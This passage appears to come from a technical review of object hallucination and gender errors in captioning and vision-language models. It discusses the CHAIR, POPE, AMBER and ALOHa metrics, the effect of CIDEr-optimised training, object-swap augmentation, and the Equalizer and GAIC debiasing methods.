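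*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the usual design, in which models compute their loss only at text positions. The vectors for the image patches therefore receive gradients only through the words that draw on them. In the last step of this path, the attention weights scale the gradient, so a patch that gets little attention gets little correction. Such a patch could continue to be neglected, though indirect learning is not a fault in itself, since every hidden layer of a network learns that way. The paper's remedy is a second loss at the image positions.

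One measurement suggests that language does not always dominate the training gradient. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) separated the gradient into a language part and a visual part while one model learned to match another model's predictions. The ordinary gradient lay about midway between the two directions. The paper still recommends giving the visual part more weight, because poor perception was limiting the model's performance. The balance may be different when a model learns from human captions.

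If the problem is that too few words depend on the image, an obvious remedy is to give those words more weight in training. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026) tried this in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*. They first measured how much the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) changed when noise almost hid the image. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 COCO images, most tokens hardly depended on the image, and about 95% of hallucinations occurred within three tokens of such a token. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because when most tokens are of this kind, nearly every word is close to one.

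Shen and colleagues then trained models with extra weight on the tokens that the image made more likely. In all five comparisons, the models named more of the objects that were present. The share of descriptions with at least one object hallucination fell in three comparisons but rose in the other two, in one case from 54.2% to 56.8%. Extra weight on tokens that the image made less likely lowered the share in all five. Because these tokens are correct words in the training text, the extra weight may work by correcting cases in which the model misreads the image. Rewarding image-dependent words more is apparently not enough if the model still reads images badly.

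### Inputs that training never includes

Proposition 2 concerns missing images. In ordinary training data, every question comes with an image that it is about, so the loss never includes the model's output for a blank or unrelated image. Two models that behave identically on the training data have the same loss, even if they behave completely differently on blank or unrelated images. This part of the proposition follows directly from the definition of the loss.

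The model must still produce some output for a blank image, and the second part of the proposition concerns what that output will be. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model acts as if it averaged its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here a is an answer, q the question, v a possible image, and p̂(v | q) the probability that the model implicitly gives that image. If one kind of image is much more likely than the others, the model answers roughly as if it had received an image of that kind. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a blank image and the question of where the colon was most prominent, and it answered that this was the upper right quadrant. The averaging is an assumption that fits such answers, but the proof does not show that models compute anything like it.

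If the implicit probabilities in the formula match the real frequencies of images, the average equals p(a | q), which is the output of the best model that ignores images. In that case, even a model that reads every real image perfectly would give the typical answer when the image is missing, so a mirage does not prove that a model ignores the images it receives.

An experiment supports the first part of the proposition. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions paired only with their correct images, then tested it on 1,500 inputs with blank or wrong images. The share of mirages rose from 45% to 96%, although adding examples in which the right response is to decline reduced it sharply. Another language model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels showed that it counted too many as mirages, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

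Proposition 2 applies less well to captions of real photographs. COCO contains dark garments and people seen from behind, so training covers cases where the visual evidence is unclear. In those cases the model fills in a typical detail because it learned to from annotators' guesses, not because the loss leaves its behaviour undetermined.

### What the argument leaves open

Ahmed and colleagues write that more training, or more data of the same kind, cannot separate a model that uses the image from one that ignores it, but this is strictly true only if the image adds no information. If it adds even 0.05 bits per word, the model that uses the image has the lower loss, and enough training on enough data should favour it. They are more careful after the proof, where they write that the loss cannot rule out a model that ignores the image and nearly reaches the optimum, but that the proof does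 not show that training selects such a model.

If this argument is right, models should also answer without an image more readily where images add little. Ahmed and colleagues found this pattern in the averages for ten subject areas, where the rate of answering without the image had a correlation of −0.87 with the accuracy that the image adds. But the correlation was −0.07 within multiple-choice questions and −0.05 within open-ended questions, so the pattern may reflect the format of the questions more than the information in the images.

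Models use the image more in some predictions than in others. In the gap-filling experiment by Fang and colleagues, adding the image corrected only some of the sentences for which the text alone had led to a wrong word. Where Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word, it still correctly answered 93% of questions such as whether anyone in the picture was playing soccer. This suggests that the relevant visual information had reached the model but did not determine its choice of word. A tendency to say yes could explain part of this result, because the correct answer to these questions was always yes. When the correct answer was no, as for whether the women were playing volleyball, the model was right only 16% of the time, compared with 60% for sentences that the image had corrected. In all five models tested, the stronger the preference for the wrong word from text alone, the more often the model was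 still wrong after the image was added, as the calculation with odds would predict.

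## Measuring objects that are not in the image

BLEU and CIDEr, the usual scores for captions, measure overlap with human captions and do not count the things a model has made up. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which does count them. Researchers were still using it in 2026.

### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

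CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

To find the objects in a caption, a program turns each word into its singular form and looks it up in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 object categories, in which "player", for example, counts as a person. The program treats two-word names separately, so a hot dog does not count as a dog.

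The program also needs a list of the objects in the image. The list contains every object that is either labeled in COCO's annotations or named in the human captions, because each source includes objects that the other misses. COCO has a label for dining tables but none for coffee tables, which people often just call tables in their captions. Caption writers also leave out many objects that have labels. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, CHAIR wrongly counted more objects as invented.

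For the image of the woman on the phone, the model Neural Baby Talk generated "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The program finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in this caption. Only the bench is absent from the image, so CHAIRi is 1/3, and the caption counts as one with an invented object. Another model, TopDown, generated "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which has a CHAIRi of 0. CIDEr was higher for the caption with the bench (87) than for the accurate one (54).

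### What the first counts showed

Rohrbach and colleagues compared models that differ in how the image reaches the decoder. LRCN and FC compress the whole image into one vector, which LRCN supplies at every word and FC only at the start. Att2In and TopDown divide the image into a grid and give each cell a weight. UpDn weights the regions from its object detector instead. Neural Baby Talk builds its sentences around the names of detected objects. The last two columns of the table show the same models after further training to raise their CIDEr scores.

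| Model | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CIDEr after CIDEr training | CHAIRs after CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| UpDn | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 105.1 | 7.4% | – | – |

With ordinary training, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the model, named at least one object missing from the image. Models that could weigh separate parts of the image did better than the two that received it as a single vector. LRCN did worst even though it receives the image at every word, which is consistent with the overfitting Vinyals and colleagues found when they gave their model the image at every word.

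These figures come from test photographs that resemble the training set. In a harder split of COCO, the pairs of objects in the test captions never appear together in the training captions. On this split, the share of TopDown's captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and FC's share rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. In another test, the researchers removed certain objects from the training set completely, and TopDown's share rose to 12.1%. Neural Baby Talk seemed to improve on the new pairs, to 6.2%, but its detector had already been trained on those photographs.

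Furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of the invented objects, depending on the model. The most common invented object in nearly every model was a dining table, which often followed the word "sitting" or "top", as in "a pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". An invented sink often followed "kitchen", and an invented bed often followed "laying".

### Why a better caption score can mean more inventions

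The additional training has the model write whole captions, scores each one with CIDEr, and makes high-scoring captions more probable. It raised TopDown's CIDEr score by almost 10 points, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. The rate of invented objects also rose for Att2In and UpDn, did not change for LRCN, and fell slightly for FC.

A wrong object lowers a caption's CIDEr score only a little, because the other words can still match the human captions, while a right object can raise it a lot. As an invented example, suppose that annotators mention every bench, and that ending a caption with "on a bench" adds 30 points if the image contains a bench and subtracts 10 if it doesn't. Adding the phrase then raises the average score whenever the chance of a bench is above one in four. At a chance of 40%, it adds 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average,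 although 60% of the captions that use it are false.

For a photograph of a bed with no cat in it, the TopDown model wrote "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room", which got a CIDEr score of 69.7. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked the model from naming absent objects, it wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it", which scored 52.5. Across individual captions, CIDEr had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.26 with the absence of invented objects. The researchers also asked people to rate captions of 500 images from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with these ratings was 0.28, and adding CHAIR raised it to 0.32. This small gain suggests that people penalize invented objects more than CIDEr does.

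A different reward can have the opposite effect. One model in the study learned to write captions that a second network could not tell apart from human ones. Its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but so did the share of its captions with an invented object, from 10.7% to 8.2%.

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* that a model rewarded only for a low CHAIR score can lower it by mentioning fewer objects. Their reward therefore combines precision, the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, with recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. Training with this reward reduced object hallucination in the vision-language model InstructBLIP by up to 41% on COCO without lowering the coverage of real objects.

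### Whether the image or the words caused an error

To find out whether errors such as the invented table came from the image or from the words, Rohrbach and colleagues computed a score from each of the two helper models described earlier. Image consistency is the probability that the image model, which is given only the image, assigns to an object named in the caption. Language consistency is 1/R, where R is the word's rank in the predictions of the language model, which is given only the preceding words. A word ranked first scores 1, and a word ranked fourth scores 0.25.

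They then simplified TopDown step by step, keeping the other settings identical. The complete model invented an object in 10.8% of its captions. When the decoder received a plain average of the grid cells instead of a weighted one, the share rose to 14.2%. It rose to 25.7% when the decoder received a single ready-made vector for the whole image instead of the grid. Removing one of the two LSTMs made no further difference, and supplying the image only at the start lowered the share to 23.6%. Most of the benefit that people attributed to attention, the weighting of grid cells, therefore came from having detailed information about different parts of the image.

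The more objects a version invented, the more its errors resembled the language model's and the less they resembled the image model's. The earlier odds calculation predicts this pattern for a decoder that gets less evidence from the image, but five versions of one model are a small sample, and similar errors do not prove a shared cause. On the test with new object pairs, image consistency fell, while language consistency was similar across the versions.

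FC's errors were more like the language model's early in training and more like the image model's later, so it apparently learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture. In this model, at least, predicting well from text did not permanently stop visual learning.

On average, an invented object was the sixth word of a nine-word caption. Rohrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier words may have triggered the invention. Position alone is weak evidence, since a caption's second or third noun comes late whether it is right or wrong. The researchers' comparison of TopDown with its blocked version is more informative about what follows an invented object. The two versions write identical words until the ordinary one names an absent object, and the words after that differed 47.3% of the time. One invention could also lead to another. An invented cat was sometimes followed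 by an invented chair, and an invented dog by a frisbee.

### Training on captions with swapped objects

If models mention a surfboard that isn't in the image because surfboards often appear with beaches in the captions, one remedy is to make such pairs less predictable. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did this without collecting new photographs. They tested the method on UpDn and on AoA, a transformer-based captioning model.

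1. They gave the model the names of the objects in the image as an additional input, next to the usual region vectors. In training, these names came from COCO's labels. In testing, they came from an object detector.
2. They removed the adjectives attached to objects in the captions. "A small black cat is sitting on top of an old table" became "A cat is sitting on top of a table", because "small" and "black" would not suit every replacement.
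3. They replaced one object with another, both in the caption and in the list of names. "A person is playing with a dog" could become "a fork is playing with a dog".
4. At each training step, a virtual coin toss determined whether the model learned from the original caption or the altered one.

Biten and colleagues tried three ways to choose the replacement. The simplest gives all 80 categories the same chance. The second favours objects that rarely appear with the other object in the caption. The third does the same but updates the co-occurrence counts after every swap, so that repeated swaps do not make a rare pair common.

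| Input and training | UpDn: CHAIRs | UpDn: CIDEr | AoA: CHAIRs | AoA: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1% | 108.4 | 9.1% | 111.0 |
| With object names | 6.4% | 112.7 | 7.1% | 110.0 |
| With object names and swaps (updated counts) | 5.9% | 110.7 | 6.2% | 111.3 |

The object names brought most of the improvement. For UpDn, they account for 3.7 of the 4.2 percentage points, and the swaps account for 0.5. The swaps helped AoA more, and they had a larger effect when correct object names replaced the detector's in testing. AoA's share then fell from 4.4% to 2.7%. In the example behind the paper's title, AoA had described a man on a beach "holding a frisbee", and after the new training it correctly mentioned a clock.

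Training on the altered examples makes the model rely more on the list of names. When a caption about a dog is changed to one about a fork, the region vectors still describe a dog and only the list contains the fork, so the model can lower its loss by following the names. Biten and colleagues confirmed this by blanking out one input at a time. Without the region vectors, UpDn mentioned absent objects in 35.8% of captions if it had trained with names but no altered examples, and in 20.2% if it had trained with both. They present the weaker dependence on visual features as an advantage, but it also means that captions repeat more of the detector's mistakes.

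The method also leaves verbs unchanged, so the altered captions keep the original "sitting" or "running" even when the object changes. Biten and colleagues suggest a similar treatment for actions. These captions contain no adjectives for the objects, so the model can't learn anything new about colours or materials from them.

### What CHAIR leaves out

The caption "a man wearing a suit holding a banana" gets a perfect CHAIR score because the photograph contains a person and a banana. CHAIR doesn't check for the suit, because COCO's 80 categories include people, ties, handbags and bananas, but no suits, jackets or dresses. It also wouldn't detect an error if the person were a woman, because "man" and "woman" both count as "person".

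CHAIR counts an invented person only if the image contains no people at all. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the image shows a lone skier, but InstructBLIP also described a snowboarder, a group of spectators, snow-covered trees and a chairlift. CHAIR would probably miss all four, because the skier is a person and the 80 categories don't include trees or chairlifts.

CHAIR also counts some correct words as hallucinations. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) excluded "orange" because CHAIR often counted the colour as the fruit. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) notes that CHAIR may also make this error when an object is in the photograph but not in the labels or the captions.

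Longer captions raise CHAIRs almost automatically. If each mentioned object had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an error, compared with 40% of captions with ten. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description".

| Model | Words (short caption) | CHAIRs (short caption) | Words (brief description) | CHAIRs (brief description) |
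|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

LLaVA's CHAIRi also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so an object mentioned in its longer texts was more likely to be absent from the image. This agrees with the earlier finding that invented objects become more common later in a description. Rohrbach and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate among the captioning models of 2018, but all of those models wrote single sentences.

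Most CHAIR scores published today are therefore not comparable with the original ones. The usual test, as *Focus Matters* (2026) describes it, gives a model 500 COCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports object recall and average word count alongside CHAIR, which makes it easier to notice when a model improves its score by writing less. Reporting these figures also matters for remedies that change how a model selects its words, since researchers often judge them by CHAIR.

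*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed list of categories with a language model. The model extracts the visible objects and their attributes, such as "purple shirt", from the caption and from the human reference captions. The method skips words like "background" and does not penalise objects the caption marks as uncertain, as in "possibly a Frisbee". An object detector adds more objects to the reference list. Another program then pairs each object in the caption with one from that list, making the pairs as similar in meaning as possible. Each object gets a score from 0 to 1, and the caption's score is the lowest of these.

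This allows ALOHa to penalise a purple shirt where the reference has a white one, but accept plain "shirt". Its main test used captions that models wrote for COCO photographs, with the errors marked by experts. ALOHa identified a wrong object in 20.3% of the captions with an error, and CHAIR did so in 6.7%. CHAIR was far better on captions in which a program had replaced one COCO object with another, scoring 79% against ALOHa's 40%. When the replaced objects came from the wider range in nocaps, ALOHa reached 45% and CHAIR 14%.

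Graded similarity can give a high score to a wrong object that resembles the right one, which is a drawback for clothing. In one example, ALOHa gave an invented electric guitar a high score because the reference mentioned an acoustic one. A suit in place of a jacket would probably also receive only a small penalty. Petryk and colleagues also note that the method needs detailed reference captions, and that its results can change when a company updates or withdraws the language model.

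### Asking the model yes-or-no questions

A second way to avoid the problem of length is to ask the model about objects directly instead of scoring its captions. Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They chose 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. They selected the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from objects that are frequent in the whole dataset ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the photograph ("adversarial").

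InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the questions correctly with random objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. The photographs and the true objects were the same each time, so the decline shows how much harder it was for the model to reject a plausible object. This comes close to directly measuring a captioning model's tendency to add a fork to a plate of food, although the plausibility may come from the rest of the picture as well as from the words.

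Three of the five models answered yes to nearly every question. MultiModal-GPT did so almost without exception and was right half the time, yet its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is POPE's main measure, was still 66.7. LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions in the main test, and its F1 scores of 66.7 to 68.7 are about what any such model would get, however the question is worded. This weakens one argument for POPE, that it is less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's F1 score varied much less across four wordings of the question than its CHAIRi did across four wordings of the caption prompt.

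It is also unclear how well a model's answers predict what it writes. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445, and 5 appeared. Sun and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images, then asked it about each object it had mentioned. In about 10% of cases, it denied that the object was there. The two results are compatible because most of the objects a model denies would never have come up in its captions. When LLaVA-1.5's answer contradicted its description, the answer usually agreed better with object detectors, so yes-or-no tests can underestimate how much a model invents when it writes freely.

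Open questions can be harder still. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on questions whose correct answer is "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". Each model answered fewer than 10% of them correctly. Such answers made up only 0.4% of existing datasets of questions about images, so models had few examples to learn from.

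### Tests of colours, materials and other attributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined captions and questions in one test, *AMBER*. They labelled all visible objects in 1,004 photographs, including backgrounds such as floors. They also labelled attributes, contacts between objects, and absent objects that a model might wrongly mention. For captions, they report CHAIR and the share of real objects mentioned. GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR score of nine models, 4.6%, and mentioned 67% of the objects. Qwen-VL scored 5.5% and mentioned 49%. Yet 31% of GPT-4V's captions contained an invented object, compared with 24% of Qwen-VL's, probably because GPT-4V named more things.

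The attribute questions cover states (such as colour), numbers and actions. LLaVA-1.5 rejected 72% of the absent objects but only 51% of the false attributes. GPT-4V rejected about 90% of both, but it answered "no" too often on attributes, and a quarter of those "no" answers were wrong.

Later tests cover attributes in more detail. *H-POPE* (2024) extends POPE's questions to attributes and draws on a collection of attribute labels from six datasets. One of the six is COCO's captions, so annotators' guesses can be treated as correct answers.

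Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked models whether an object had a colour, material or state that annotators had marked as absent. For example, a model might identify a denim jacket as leather. The table shows how often three fairly small models wrongly answered yes.

| Model | Colour | Material | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% | 15.7% | 25.9% |
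| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% | 19.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% | 25.8% | 32.5% |

Some of these errors come from the labels rather than the model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a false-yes rate of 45.5% for "steel", but 18 of the 20 objects counted as errors did look metallic, and correcting for them lowered the rate to 4.5%. The same check did not change the 26% rate for "leather".

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the language prior explains the errors. They repeated every question with a plain grey image and recorded how strongly the model leaned towards yes. This leaning had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.18 with the errors on real photographs. The leaning with the real photograph had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.84, but that is uninformative because this leaning determines the answer. The low correlations for the grey image are evidence that many attribute errors start with poor use of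 the image. For colours, though, the models made more errors on words that they already favoured with the grey image. The result also may not hold for captions, because a question such as "Is the jacket leather?" has no run of earlier words like "a man wearing a", which makes "suit" likely.

The most reliable method for captions is still to have people mark the wrong words. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) did this for 20,000 texts in four languages in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*. They separated inventions, which are not in the image, from mischaracterisations, which describe something present incorrectly. Calling a jacket a suit is a mischaracterisation by these definitions.

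Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had annotators correct long descriptions by Gemini 3 Pro. They found errors in 26% of the descriptions of everyday scenes and in about 90% of the descriptions of film frames and posters. In everyday scenes, the errors were most often in colours or in the kind of object. The researchers had picked images likely to cause errors, so the rates for ordinary photographs are probably lower. They also tested whether other models could find the errors in place of the annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 66% of the wrong words that a program had inserted into correct descriptions, but only 12% of the wrong words that Gemini 3 Pro had written itself.

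## Guessing a person's gender from the surroundings

CHAIR does not detect when a caption calls a woman a man, so researchers test gender words separately. Many of the errors they find come from context-to-gender bias, in which a model chooses "man" or "woman" based on the surroundings rather than the person. In an example from Burns and colleagues, a standard model described a photograph of a woman at a desk as "A man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer". A map of the image regions that most influenced the word "man" highlighted the laptop.

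The earlier calculation with odds can be extended to this case, if the clues are treated as independent:

final odds = overall odds × evidence from the surroundings × evidence from the person

Suppose the training photographs show three men for every woman, and photographs of men are three times as likely as photographs of women to include a snowboard. When a new photograph includes a snowboard, the odds are 9 to 1 for "man" before the model uses anything about the rider. If a helmet and goggles leave only weak signs of a woman, favoring "woman" by 2 to 1, the final odds are 9 to 2 for "man", a probability of 82%. A clearly visible face that favored "woman" by 50 to 1 would change the word to "woman". Most of this evidence comes from the image rather than from earlier words in the caption, since a gender word usually follows only "a" or "the".

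### Error rates for women and men

Burns and colleagues started with Vinyals and colleagues' captioning model, already trained on COCO, and trained it further on photographs labelled "man" or "woman" based on their captions. They counted a caption as wrong only if it named the other gender, so "person" was never an error. The error rate was 12.8% overall, but 34.1% for women and only 4.2% for men. In a test with 500 photographs of each gender, the overall error rate rose to 19.3%.

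In a shorter version of the study, Burns and colleagues also compared how often captions mention women and men. The ratio of captions with only female words to captions with only male words was 0.47 for the human annotators and 0.27 for the model. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, the model's ratio was still only 0.60.

The surroundings led the model to overuse female words in some scenes and male words in others. Of the human captions that mentioned a person and an umbrella, 40% used a female word, compared with 64% of the model's. For motorcycles, 40% of the human captions used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. Kitchens appear in a larger share of the women's photographs than of the men's, and human captions of kitchen scenes mentioned nearly as many women as men (a ratio of 0.95), but the model's ratio of women to men was only 0.59. Its general preference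 for "man" apparently outweighed whatever it had learned about women and kitchens.

### Training with the person hidden

To correct these errors, Burns and colleagues built Equalizer, which adds two terms to the usual training loss. The Appearance Confusion Loss uses copies of the photographs in which the average colour of the image fills the person's outline. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", the loss is

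| p("woman" | earlier words, masked image) − p("man" | earlier words, masked image) |

The outer bars mean that only the size of the difference matters. The loss is zero if both words have a probability of 0.4, or if both have a probability of 0 and the model writes "person". The loss penalises a model that still gives "man" a higher probability because a snowboard is visible. The model also learns to predict the caption's other words from the masked image, so it continues to describe what remains visible.

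The Confident Loss uses the original photographs. For a photograph of a woman, it is

p("man" | earlier words, image) / (p("woman" | earlier words, image) + ε)

and for a man the two words change places. The small number ε prevents division by zero. With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", the loss is about 0.4. It would still be about 0.4 with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93. The model therefore has to separate the two gender words, but it can give most of the probability to "person".

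The total loss is the cross-entropy plus the Confident Loss plus ten times the Appearance Confusion Loss. The table compares Equalizer with versions that use only one of the new losses and with two simpler remedies. One remedy shows photographs of women more often during training so that women and men appear equally often, and the other multiplies the cross-entropy on gender words by ten.

| Training | Error, ordinary test | Error, equal numbers | Women called men | Women, neutral word | Men called women | Men, neutral word |
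|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 19.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equal numbers | 12.9% | 18.3% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Heavier gender words | 13.6% | 16.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Confusion loss only | 9.6% | 13.9% | 24.8% | 29.1% | 3.5% | 35.4% |
| Confident loss only | 7.6% | 10.1% | 16.0% | 27.8% | 4.2% | 28.3% |
| Both (Equalizer) | 7.0% | 8.1% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

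Equalizer uses more neutral words, but this explains only part of its improvement. When the ordinary model used a gendered word for a woman, the word was wrong 42% of the time, compared with 18% for Equalizer. For men, the error rate rose slightly, from 5% to 7%. The ratio of women to men in Equalizer's captions was 0.44, close to the 0.47 in human captions.

The benefit was greatest in surroundings more typical of women. In photographs with umbrellas, the error fell from 30% to 18%, and in those with kitchens from 28% to 18%. In photographs with snowboards, it rose slightly, from 7.3% to 8.1%, and in those with the word "baseball" from 7.2% to 11.3%. The surroundings already favoured the right word for most people in those pictures, so relying on them less could do little to reduce the error.

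### Whether the word depended on the person

A model can name the right gender without relying on the person in the image. In one example, both the ordinary model and Equalizer wrote "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", but the ordinary model's heat map did not point to the man. To test for this, Burns and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image raised the probability of a word. They found the point with the most influence on the gender word and checked whether it lay inside the person's outline. They gave all the models the human captions so that differences between the models' own captions could not affect the result.

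In the shorter version by Burns and colleagues, the most influential point lay on the person in 40.7% of cases for the ordinary model and 48.7% for Equalizer, compared with about 20% for a random point. The ordinary model therefore used the person to some extent, and Equalizer's most influential point still lay elsewhere in about half the photographs. However, the heat map is only eight cells by eight, so it can easily miss a small person.

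The researchers repeated the test by blanking out one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the word's probability fell. For photographs of men, the share of hits rose from 40.4% to 51.1%. When the most influential point was not on the person, it was more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases in photographs of women, and on trucks, couches and pizzas in photographs of men.

The masked photographs test this guessing more directly. Equalizer still used male words about twice as often as female ones when the person was hidden. The ratio of male to female words was 2.9 with only the Appearance Confusion Loss, 3.5 with only the Confident Loss, and higher still for the other models. Equalizer therefore reduced guessing from the surroundings but did not eliminate it.

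### A test with less one-sided surroundings

A test with equal numbers of women and men is still biased if the women are mostly in kitchens and the men mostly on surfboards. Tang and colleagues therefore also balanced the objects in the test set described earlier. The average error rose from 7.7% to 12.1% on this set, where their eleven models got the gender wrong for an average of 16.7% of the women and 7.7% of the men.

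The ordinary test was especially misleading for AdapAtt, the gated model of Lu and colleagues. Its error was 5.5% on the ordinary test, among the lowest of all the models, but 15.3% on the new set, among the highest. On the new set, it described 26.8% of the women as men. Its CIDEr score of 98.2 did not reveal this problem, because a wrong gender word, like a wrong object, lowers a caption's score only slightly.

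In the comparison by Rohrbach and colleagues, models with attention invented fewer objects, but here attention did not reduce gender errors. Three models that apply attention to a grid of image cells gave the wrong gender for 22.6% of women on average, compared with 15.8% for two models without attention. Tang and colleagues suggest that attention makes it easier for models to learn visual concepts, including misleading ones. The two models that used an object detector gave the wrong gender for about 9% of women. With so few models, other differences between them could explain part of these gaps.

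Additional training to raise CIDEr scores increased gender errors as well as invented objects. In three models, it raised the share of women described as men by an average of 5 percentage points. In the fourth, LRCN, that share fell, but the share of men described as women rose by 4 percentage points.

### Why equal numbers and heavier penalties do little

Tang and colleagues tried several remedies on Att, an attention model from 2015. The table gives the results on their new test set.

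| Training | Women right | Women called men | Men right | Men called women | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2% | 25.1% | 62.7% | 4.4% | 95.1 |
| Equal numbers | 54.3% | 24.3% | 69.7% | 7.4% | 93.9 |
| Gender words weighted ×5 | 60.3% | 22.4% | 73.2% | 8.1% | 94.1 |
| Gender words weighted ×10 | 70.6% | 26.4% | 81.4% | 10.5% | 93.5 |
| GAIC | 62.0% | 16.9% | 77.3% | 4.2% | 93.7 |
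| GAIC with some outlines | 64.1% | 13.1% | 75.3% | 4.0% | 94.6 |

Researchers trained a captioning model further on 4,000 photographs of each gender, and the share of women it called men fell by less than a percentage point. Equal totals leave the links between gender and surroundings in place. Suppose a dataset has three times as many men as women, and its surfing photographs show 900 men and 100 women. Using every photograph of a woman three times equalises the totals, but the model then learns from 900 surfing men and 300 surfing women, so a surfboard still favours "man" by 3 to 1.

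A heavier weight on gender words has a different weakness, which is that it pushes the model to choose a gender even when the evidence is poor. When an annotator wrote "woman", the cross-entropy loss penalises any probability the model gives to "person" as well as to "man", and the weight multiplies this loss by ten. With this weight, neutral words for women fell from 22.7% to 2.9%, and the model gave both the right and the wrong gender more often. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, the heavier weight also made neutral words less common, but it only halved them for women, and the share of women called men fell somewhat.

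### Moving the attention to the person

Tang and colleagues' own remedy is GAIC (Guided Attention Image Captioning), which tries to make the model base its gender word on the person without being given the person's outline. During training, the model first produces its usual caption, along with the attention map for the gender word. GAIC then erases the parts of the image with the most attention:

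remaining image = image − image × mask(attention for the gender word)

The mask is close to 1 where attention exceeds a threshold and close to 0 elsewhere. The same network then captions the image with the high-attention regions removed, and the target caption has "person" in place of "man" or "woman". If the attention was on a laptop, the loss is high because the target caption still mentions the laptop, which is no longer visible. If the attention was on the person, the evidence of gender is removed and the neutral caption fits. The total loss is the ordinary caption loss plus 0.1 times the loss on the masked image.

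GAIC reduced the share of women called men from 25.1% to 16.9% without using gender-neutral words more often. When researchers also supplied the person's outline for 10% of the images, the share fell to 13.1%. The strongest attention was on the person in 64.2% of cases, up from 61.1%. That increase is small compared with the fall in errors, so better-placed attention may not fully explain the improvement.

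GAIC did less well for men on a harder test. Tang and colleagues divided COCO again so that many pairings of gender and object in the test photographs, such as women with skateboards, were the opposite of those in training. GAIC lowered the share of women called men from 28.3% to 18.0%, but the share of men called women rose from 4.9% to 10.7%.

Bhargava separated gender prediction from captioning. She trained the captioning model on captions with gender-neutral words and trained a separate classifier to predict gender from a crop or outline of the person. The system then added the classifier's prediction to the caption. It did better than a model trained on gendered captions on photographs that went against the usual pairings. Users can also change how the system judges gender without retraining the captioning model. However, a crop still includes clothing and some background. Using only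 faces would avoid this, but a face detector failed on most of the COCO images she tried.

### When "person" is the better word

If goggles and a thick jacket hide a snowboarder's gender, or if only somebody's hands are visible, "person" is more accurate than either gendered word. But if the photograph clearly shows a woman, "person" leaves out something that most annotators would mention. More than half of the words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered. A test that counts only wrong genders would give a perfect score to a model that always wrote "person".

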